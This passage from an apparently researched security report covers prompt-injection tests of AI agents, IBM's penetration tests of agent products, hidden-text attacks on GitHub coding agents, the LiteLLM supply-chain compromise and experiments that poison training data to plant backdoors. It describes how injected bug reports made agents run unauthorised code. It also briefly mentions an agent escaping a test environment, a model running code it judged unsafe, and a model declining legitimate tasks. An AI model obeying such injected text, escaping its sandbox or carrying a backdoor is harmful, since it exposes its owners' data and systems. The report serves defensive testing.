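Tests by outsiders are less reassuring. The security company PromptArmor has built a benchmark in which agents do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from alarming results. But if its claim is right, every other known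 benchmark had recorded no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which a buyer could easily have mistaken for immunity.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives too good a result

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called Auto Mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces the usual requests for the user's permission. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test how well it resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for this agent. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger arranged for an ordinary task to lead the agent into danger, without giving it any harmful instruction.

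The two results are consistent. With 720 independent tries, a score of zero would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are much alike, and if the test effectively contained only 72 separate tries, the bound is about 4%. Neither bound applies to Rehberger's attack, because it was not drawn from the same collection. The bounds apply only to further attacks of the kind in the test, and an attacker can choose another kind.

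A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Developers see which attacks worked and train the next model to resist them, so the score improves even if the model is no better at resisting new ones. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the common tests no longer told strong models apart and that human red teaming could not keep up, so the company trained a model, GPT-Red, to look for new weaknesses.

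Tests with adaptive attackers, whether people or programs, are more realistic because the attackers can observe a defence and change their approach. The results are also harder to compare, since a better attacker raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. A fixed test is still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. Before deciding whether to give an assistant access to confidential files, the owner needs a recent adaptive test of that assistant with its own tools, and needs to know how many attempts the attackers had.

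### Better models or tighter limits

Because success rates have fallen, some people think developers may eventually solve prompt injection by training models well enough. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may already have solved it for browser agents. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, credits the model's training along with two other layers, Auto Mode and probes that look for injections. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that with all three, the success rate drops to "~0".

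Rehberger's attack counts against both claims, since it worked against Claude Code with Opus 5 and Auto Mode on. Even without that attack, a test of 129 browser scenarios couldn't support the broader claim. If the scenarios were independent, zero successful attacks would still only put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate in scenarios of the same kind.

David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever find a complete fix. He compares the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

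David C concludes that designers should ask what would happen if an attacker directly controlled the tools the model can use. If the harm would be unacceptable and ordinary code can't limit it, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became common as companies put databases behind their websites and declined only after years of breaches led to safer defaults.

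The laboratories' official positions are closer to his than the headlines suggest. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The company has since put a great deal of work into training against it. A 1% attack success rate for one of Anthropic's earlier models was still a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. There is still disagreement about how much freedom an assistant should have while some attacks succeed.

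That depends on how many attacks arrive and what each success can do. Suppose a large company's assistant receives 100 hostile emails a day, and each has a 0.21% chance of succeeding, Astra's rate in OpenAI's own test. The company should expect about one success every five days. That would be a nuisance if a successful email could only spoil its own summary, but few companies could accept it if the email could make the assistant search every file the employee is allowed to open and send the contents anywhere.

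PYMNTS describes Microsoft's methods for marking untrusted text and detecting attacks, and also a Microsoft system called FIDES, which controls the flow of information. In such a system, ordinary code labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and tracks those labels as the model works. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the code can block confidential data from leaving the company, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. In an attack like EchoLeak, untrusted text could still reach the assistant, and the assistant could still read private data, but it couldn't send that data out.

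Attack success rates don't measure how much useful work limits like these prevent. An employee may want the assistant to read a supplier's email, compare it with a confidential contract and send a reply. That task requires untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, all at once. The owner can require a person to approve the reply, but people who approve hundreds of harmless messages soon stop reading them. Limits on sending also don't stop an email from making the assistant give its own user a false answer, since no data has to leave the company.

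Relying on the model alone to resist attacks still seems unwise. Better training has clearly reduced how often attacks succeed, and it helps in tasks that fixed limits would make impossible. But some attacks still succeed, and permissions remain easier to test than the model's judgement. It makes sense to use the most resistant model available and still design the permissions as though it will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The isolation and permissions of agents then need separate tests, such as those IBM ran on two products.

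The owner can also watch for attacks in progress. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that failed requests to tools may reveal an attack early. For example, a sudden, failed attempt by the assistant to send mail to an unknown address is a warning sign. This helps only if someone is looking at the logs, so a test should include a failed attempt of this kind and record how long the security team takes to respond.

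## IBM's penetration tests of two AI agent products

In 2025 a team at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team got both products to run unauthorised code, which could then reach data well outside the task.

The paper covers one team's tests of two unnamed products and gives no failure rates, so it can't show how common these flaws are or how often each attack worked. It is more useful for understanding what caused the flaws, because the testers later asked the developers what protection they had relied on.

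### An assistant that repairs bugs

The first product worked on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their code in projects called repositories. When a repository's owner tagged a bug report, a group of AI agents read the report and a copy of the code, then suggested a fix. A second group could then write the new code and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer accepts or rejects.

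The testers assumed two kinds of attacker. An outsider could read the code and report bugs but not change anything, and had to wait for the owner to tag the report. Someone with write access to one repository might try to get into other people's repositories or the servers that ran the assistant. Neither could see the model's prompts or internal state. The testers had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, though they say this only saved time. They attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the live service.

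Outsiders could steer the assistant through bug reports. It compared each report with the code but often relied on the report when they disagreed. A report of an invented error could lead it to change its working copy of the code to match the report, then recommend a fix based on that change. The owner's code stayed the same until someone accepted the fix, which might contain a new vulnerability. Attackers could also practise on their own repositories, because the assistant was open to the public and posted detailed replies even when an attack failed.

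A bug report could also make the assistant run unauthorised code on its server. The testers connected from the server to a computer they controlled, and found they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant. One hostile report could therefore have exposed the code of other projects.

### A platform for building agents

The second product let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer. They wanted to know whether a customer could use a chatbot to get into the platform's servers or other people's data. They didn't count being able to build a malicious chatbot as a flaw. The paper doesn't say whether they had source code or a separate copy of the product for this test.

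The testers found two ways to run any code they liked. They could ask the model, which warned that the code might be unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway, or they could use a debugging page that ran customers' own tools without involving the model.

The platform was meant to let customers run code, so the more serious flaws lay in what that code could reach. It ran in a container, a partly closed-off area of a server. The container didn't limit outgoing connections, and it held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's files. The developers had set few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before releasing a chatbot, but customers didn't control the server and so couldn't fix the container's isolation.

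### Why the safeguards failed

The developers of the bug-repair assistant relied heavily on the owner's approval. They considered anyone who tagged a report to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the assistant read all the text in a report, including text that GitHub's pages don't display, so an owner could study the page carefully and still approve instructions they couldn't see.

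The owner also gave approval before the assistant had chosen any action. Developers could inspect the finished repair later, but they couldn't tell from it what the assistant had done on its server. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, recommends treating code review and approval of actions as separate checks.

Asking for approval of every action would close that gap in principle, but people approve nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of that agent's permission requests. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.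 The difference is too large to dismiss, although the company had an interest in this result and testers may be less careful in a study than with their own code.

People seem to do better when approval requests are fewer and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules to allow a kind of action, forbid it or ask each time, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and mostly said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules. Some were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm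 a flight, but 17 of the 23 people asked let the assistant read private messages.

Requests can also leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that trust and time pressure affect how closely people check an agent, and recommended making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

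The bug-repair assistant also had a list of permitted commands. Its developers compiled the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. But some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The software only compared each command's text with the list and didn't analyze what the command would do. Once it found a match, it skipped the check for forbidden commands.

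Users who write their own lists make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Finally, the developers relied on the monitoring on their cloud servers, which had previously hosted ordinary applications. The monitoring didn't flag the attack because the assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

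### Later tests and a real attack

The assistant that IBM tested ran on open models available in 2025, and newer models are harder to steer. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub bug reports, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. It didn't count attacks in visible text, so the true number is higher. More than half of the 43 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, as in IBM's first test.

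Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks against five recent models with simulated tools. One small, fast model complied with 8 of the 43 attacks, and the other four models complied with none. This is only partly reassuring, because projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that read every new report. In 22 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer, so it didn't do the legitimate task either.

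*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. It tested agents from four providers, and each was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Newer models mostly resisted instructions in pull request descriptions. Attacks worked more often when the proposed change included a configuration file that the agent's software loaded as the owner's instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted these attacks too, but each attack was run only five times, and an attack with a success rate above 40% could still fail all five.

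An attack has also happened outside testing, at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 Cline set up an AI agent to sort its bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could submit a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. A security researcher reported the danger on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. Eight days later someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's software that also installed OpenClaw, a free AI assistant. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

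The added program was not malicious, but an attacker could have used the same credential to add one that was. The case supports IBM's findings better than another laboratory test would, because it began with the same design, in which strangers could write to an agent that could run commands.

### How to verify the four controls

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, narrow permissions, checks on input and output, and logs of what the agent does.

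A sandbox is a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. To check one, a tester runs a harmless program where the agent's code normally runs. The program tries to contact an outside address, open a marked file outside its working folder, reach internal services and find credentials. It also leaves a file behind, and the tester later looks for it from another customer's account. All these attempts should fail. On the second product IBM tested, this test would have revealed the open network, the certificates and the leftover files.

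The replica has to include the real network rules and credential settings. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated test environments with live GitHub workflows, in which 14 attacks had succeeded. The best simulator missed 10 of them and the other two missed all 14, because the simulators didn't reproduce details such as where the real system stores credentials. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) likewise calls for tests that measure real actions on a system as well as harmful text. Testers also need to check their own environment, since agents have left test environments, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

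**Narrow permissions.** Eykholt and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should depend on the current task, including who asked for it and which repository it concerns. A tester can create two accounts, put a different made-up secret in each account's repository, and try to get the second account's secret while the agent works for the first. The tester can also try to use each of the agent's credentials for something it shouldn't allow, such as publishing software.

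Cline's agent had permission only to read code and write to bug reports. But it shared temporary storage with the process that published releases, so an attacker could reach the publishing credentials. A review of the permissions alone would have missed this, so testers also need to list everything the agent shares with more powerful programs. After a repair, they should try the old credential to confirm it no longer works. Cline had relied on a management page that showed no active credentials, and now tests the credential directly.

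To check the agent's input, the tester compares the text it receives with what a person sees on the page and reports any difference. Removing hidden text stopped every successful attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay. But most of the hidden text they found was legitimate, and projects often use it to instruct their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing it only when outsiders wrote it. To check the agent's output, the tester can plant a made-up secret, as in the Copilot test, and see whether the agent can post it in a public comment.

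Isbarov and colleagues measured how several countermeasures affected both ordinary tasks and attacks on agents that review pull requests:

| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the repository's credential on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove files that may contain instructions | 4 | 3 |
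| These three measures together | 4 | 2 |
| Accept changes only from trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures | 3 | 0 |

The first measure has no downside in this test, so there is little reason not to use it. Accepting only trusted authors stops all nine attacks because they all come from outsiders, but it also prevents outsiders from getting the automated review. Restricting tools can't stop an attacker from persuading the agent to overlook a flaw, since the agent needs no tool to leave something out of its review.

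IBM's testers found that the products didn't always record what the agent had read, decided and done. To test the logs, a tester can make the agent attempt something forbidden, as with Copilot, then ask someone who has only the logs to work out which text prompted the action, which tool the agent used and what happened. The tester also notes whether an alarm stopped the action, because monitoring often detects actions only after they happen.

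### OpenClaw and the difficulty of configuring defences

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design and code as of February 2026 to see whether agent security had improved since their tests. OpenClaw connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and can run commands, use a browser and change files on its user's computer. They chose it partly because companies often base their own agents on open-source projects like it.

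They found many more defences in OpenClaw than in the two products, including lists of permitted users and tools, containers for running tools, and malware scans for add-ons. Its developers had also claimed to have mathematically proved some of its security properties, but had withdrawn the published details. The main conversation still ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges. In theory, an injected instruction could make the agent change its own settings and turn its defences off.

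The defences were also hard to configure. Separate rules applied to the whole installation, each agent, each conversation and each tool, and users had to know which rules overrode others. A user could easily write a valid rule that permitted more than they meant to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar difficulty with Claude Code's sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each added capability.

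OpenClaw has changed since the review. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw that let unsafe settings open a way out of the sandbox, and a fix that checks those settings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that from about April, commands run in a sandbox by default if the necessary software is installed. It also warns that injected instructions can still misuse anything inside the sandbox, so credentials and private files should stay outside it.

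OpenClaw's *Security* page now describes the defaults as conservative and gives a command for auditing an installation. But it links to nine pages on hardening. OpenClaw still lets users turn the sandbox off or exempt particular tools, and it doesn't claim to protect users who share an installation from one another if they are hostile.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of OpenClaw produced 680 findings. The scanning tool marked 615 of them as probable false alarms, and 31 of the remaining 65 were confirmed. One add-on included an instruction for the agent to edit a memory file that influences its later conversations, so a single bad instruction could affect the agent long after the session in which it arrived.

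An audit command can detect settings that are usually dangerous, but it can't check whether the settings match what the owner intended. If the owner meant to let colleagues ask about the calendar but accidentally let them read every file, each setting may look valid by itself. A tester should therefore ask the owner for a short list of things that must never happen, such as a colleague in a group chat obtaining a private file. The tester then tries to make each one happen from an account with that colleague's access, and repeats the attempts whenever the owner changes a rule or adds a tool.

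## LiteLLM and Mercor: a breach through a shared software library

An owner who retests an assistant after each of her own changes can still miss changes that outsiders make to the software it depends on. Many AI applications use LiteLLM, a free software library. In March 2026, intruders published two versions of it that stole credentials. The companies affected included Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories.

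### Why LiteLLM handles valuable credentials

Each AI provider has its own format for requests. LiteLLM lets a programmer write every request in one format and passes it to any of more than a hundred models. It can run inside a single application or as a gateway, a server that handles all of a company's requests to AI models and keeps budgets and logs in one place. At the insurance company, it would sit between the application code and the model, and the employee asking about parental leave would never see it.

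A gateway needs a key for each provider's service, and LiteLLM keeps those keys in a database. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out that this puts the most valuable keys in a company's AI system all in one place. A thief can use them to run AI models at the company's expense. The same machine may also hold credentials for cloud accounts and other databases.

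Programmers and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python libraries, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### From the scanner to the library

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, in the automated process that tests and publishes new versions. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how intruders got into Trivy's own automated process in late February through a configuration mistake and took a powerful access token. Trivy's team announced the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to the vulnerability record at Mondoo, the team also didn't revoke all the old credentials at once. For a few days, an intruder with a token that still worked could have copied the new ones.

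On 19 March the intruders published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so even a project set to use a version from years ago received the new malicious code. The real scan still ran and gave its usual results. Trivy's team contained the attack after about three hours, although projects could still download the altered add-on until the next morning.

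In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain what they think happened next. Their release process didn't fix which version of the Trivy scanner it used, and it ran a compromised one. All the steps shared one environment, which also held long-lasting credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read those credentials, so the intruders obtained them.

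At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the intruders uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys to other servers and any secrets in the settings of running programs, and sent what they found to the intruders.

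Integrity360 also reports that researchers at FutureSearch noticed the attack about an hour later, because a mistake in the malicious code crashed one of their machines. Without that mistake, the code might well have stayed online longer.

Researchers attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. The group's name appears in the malicious Trivy code, where anyone could have put it, but Aqua Security finds the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier attacks. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign reached several other projects before LiteLLM. PyPI describes a cycle in which the intruders used credentials stolen through one package to alter the next.

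### Forty minutes or five hours

LiteLLM says in its *Security Update* (2026) that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours, and heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* gives more than five, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which blocked further downloads. This is the best figure because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. The five-hour figure is probably based on when the files were deleted, which Dholakia and Jaff say was complete by 16:00.

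The 40-minute figure doesn't fit the number of downloads. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would bring about 68,000, even if all of them fetched a malicious version. At the usual rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 2 hours 32 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs simply took the newest version. The number of victims is certainly much lower than 119,000, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

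A company that wants to know whether it was affected should still check the whole period up to 16:00, as LiteLLM advises. An unnecessary check takes little effort, and a stored copy of a package can remain after the original is removed.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the intruders claimed

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach in the week after the attack and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, lists it as the first confirmed victim to come forward.

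In June, Mercor told the affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. A package that was available for two and a half hours had led to as much as six days of access. Mercor also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in the letter, but that describes Trivy.

In a later notice, quoted in teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor says the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts. Mercor also says it has no evidence of fraud, and that the effect on customers was limited because many of them work on their own platforms.

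The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that offered the data for sale. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists the alleged contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of files, including video interviews and identity documents. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports a smaller claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos, so it may well have had some of Mercor's data. But Mercor hasn't confirmed the amount, and Nolan says it was unclear how Lapsus$ obtained any data. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, also mentions several terabytes, but it relies on press reports and court filings, so it doesn't independently confirm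 the claim.

Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it. ComplianceHub reports that OpenAI was investigating and that Anthropic had not commented publicly. Investors seem to have been less worried, since by July Mercor was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

Experts who had worked through Mercor sued almost immediately. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* cites a count of at least seven class actions by 23 April. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes one that alleges the breach affected more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1% of five million, so it could be consistent with Mercor's "very limited subset". Mercor denies the suits' allegations, some of which concern how it monitored its contractors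 rather than the breach.

The breach at Mercor may be only a small part of the damage. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious versions might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar gives the same estimate and counts about 434,000 files from automated build systems. One organisation can produce thousands of such files, so the number of files isn't a count of victims either. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP.

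### How much access a security tool needs

LiteLLM's developers ran a scanner on every release as a precaution, and the intruders got in through it. Scanning less would be the wrong response. LiteLLM kept its scans, decided to run them in a separate environment, and added another scanner that looks for unfixed versions and leaked credentials.

A scanner has to read the code it checks, but it doesn't need permission to publish that code. Owners tend to give security tools wide access because they trust them, and anyone who takes over such a tool gets the same access. The same risk applies to AI agents that run penetration tests, such as CodeWall's, if their owners give them logins to everything they test.

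A tester can check this by replacing the scanner with the same kind of harmless program used to test an agent's sandbox. The program should find no credentials unless the scan needs a login, for example to check a cloud account's settings. That credential should be read-only and expire when the scan ends. A scanner may need to download its list of known vulnerabilities, but it has no reason to send data anywhere else.

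### Checks that would have broken the chain

| Step | Check that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Intruders keep their access to Trivy after 1 March | Revoke every old credential, then try each one |
| LiteLLM's release process runs the malicious Trivy | Fix the exact version, or wait before using a new one |
| The scanner reads the publishing credentials | Run it in a separate environment without them |
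| Intruders publish LiteLLM with stolen credentials | Use credentials that expire within minutes |
| Other companies install the malicious versions | Fix the exact version, wait, or require a valid signature |
| Intruders use what they stole from those companies | Replace the credentials quickly |

Fixing versions would have helped at two steps. The March attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, because its developers had fixed the versions of the libraries in it. But a version number alone isn't enough, because it can be redirected, as Trivy's labels were. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a fingerprint of each package as well as its version number. An engineer can test a lock file by changing one character in a copy of a package and checking that the installer rejects it.

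A company that stays on a fixed version still has to update sometimes, and could do so during an attack. PyPI therefore suggests a waiting period, for example three days, before an installer accepts a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Delay also worked for Aqua Security's commercial product, which adopts changes from the free Trivy late and after a review. The malicious version of Trivy never got into it.

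Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so PyPI advises companies to let security updates through at once. The method relies on someone examining new releases in the meantime. If nobody did, the companies that waited would all install the malicious version three days later.

An inventory of components wouldn't have stopped any of these steps, but it shortens the search afterwards. Some companies had LiteLLM only because another library installed it, so the inventory has to include indirect components. It also has to show what ran on a given day as well as what is installed now. To test the inventory, someone picks a library and a past date, and the team has an hour to name every system that ran that library on that date.

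### A malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images. Intruders still published another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake in May, when a master key ended up in a public repository. Martin reports that the key opened an internal tool for running AI agents, and that LiteLLM noticed and removed the file containing the key but didn't revoke the key itself. In October, an attacker used the key to get access to LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it.

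LiteLLM's official release process then built and signed the malicious version, as KIberblick describes. A signature can prove where a file came from, but not that it is harmless. In March, requiring a signature could have exposed the false versions because the intruders had bypassed the release process, but in October the malicious version had a valid one. Short-lived credentials didn't help either, since the intruders were using the process authorized to receive them. This time the official Docker images also contained the malicious code. PyPI offered the version for less than two hours, so a three-day wait would have worked here too, but Martin cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads.

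A tester can check the approval step by using one developer's token, with permission, to try to publish a harmless release on a replica. The attempt should fail until a different person confirms it with a physical security key, which an intruder can't copy from a log or a file.

Teams also need to practice replacing keys. In the first half of 2026, Trivy's team missed some credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one, and LiteLLM removed a leaked key from view but left it working. In a rehearsal, the team picks one machine and assumes that an intruder has copied everything on it. They list every credential the machine could reach, replace them all, and try the old ones to check that they no longer work. The team has to shut the intruder out before putting new keys where the old ones were, or the intruder could copy those too, as may have happened at Trivy.

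They should also time the exercise. In October someone tried stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, so a plan that takes a week would be far too slow.

### Downloaded model files

A company that downloads a model instead of renting one also has the model file to check. The LiteLLM attacks didn't involve a model file, but one can carry the same kind of malicious code. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it opens the file, so just loading a model can run an attacker's program. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, with no code to run.

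Scanners for model files look for suspicious instructions, such as one that opens a network connection. They can miss unfamiliar instructions, so it is safer to refuse any format that can contain them. A tester can give the loading program a harmless file in such a format and check that the program refuses it. If the company needs an older file, it can convert the file to a safer format in a sandbox that has no credentials or network access. Some models also come with separate program files, which need the same checks as any other library.

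Fingerprints help here too, since they show whether the file is the one the publisher released. But neither a fingerprint nor a file scanner can show whether the model's numbers contain a backdoor.

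## Experiments on corrupted training data

A backdoor usually gets into a model through training. Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker may be able to influence a model without breaking into a computer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 count against the idea that such attacks get harder as models grow. Earlier researchers mostly assumed they would, because a few bad pages would have little effect among billions of good ones.

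### A phrase that produced nonsense

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to make the model write nonsense after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

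The team then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how unpredictable the new text was. An increase of more than 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text. The larger models were no harder to poison than the smaller ones. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. Charts published by Anthropic show the smallest model ending at about 240 and the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters at between 400 and 500.

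### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

Larger models need more training text, so the team gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on keeping the smallest model's percentage:

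| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

250 corrupted documents were enough every time. In earlier experiments, researchers had often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

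Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in these runs, so the table alone can't show which mattered. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The models began producing nonsense after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, which is the best evidence that adding clean text doesn't weaken the attack much.

A developer who collects more of the web therefore gains little protection and gives attackers more places to publish. The poisoned documents also become harder to find. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 620,000 documents in the largest model's training set would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

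The "near-constant" result is rough because the team tried only three quantities, so the number needed could vary with model size between 100 and 250. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models.

Anthropic also argues that attackers' main problem is getting specific pages into a training set, rather than the number of documents they need. This may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier upper estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough for the largest model.

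### From nonsense to harmful commands

A model that writes nonsense is a nuisance, and its users would notice. To do serious damage, a backdoor would have to cause worse behavior than that and survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It would also have to be triggered in a system with enough access to cause harm.

Souly and colleagues tested a worse behaviour during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Their backdoor made the model Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers usually control their fine-tuning data more tightly than web text, but they buy some of it from contractors. An intruder with write access at a supplier like Mercor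 could therefore do more lasting harm than one who only copies files.

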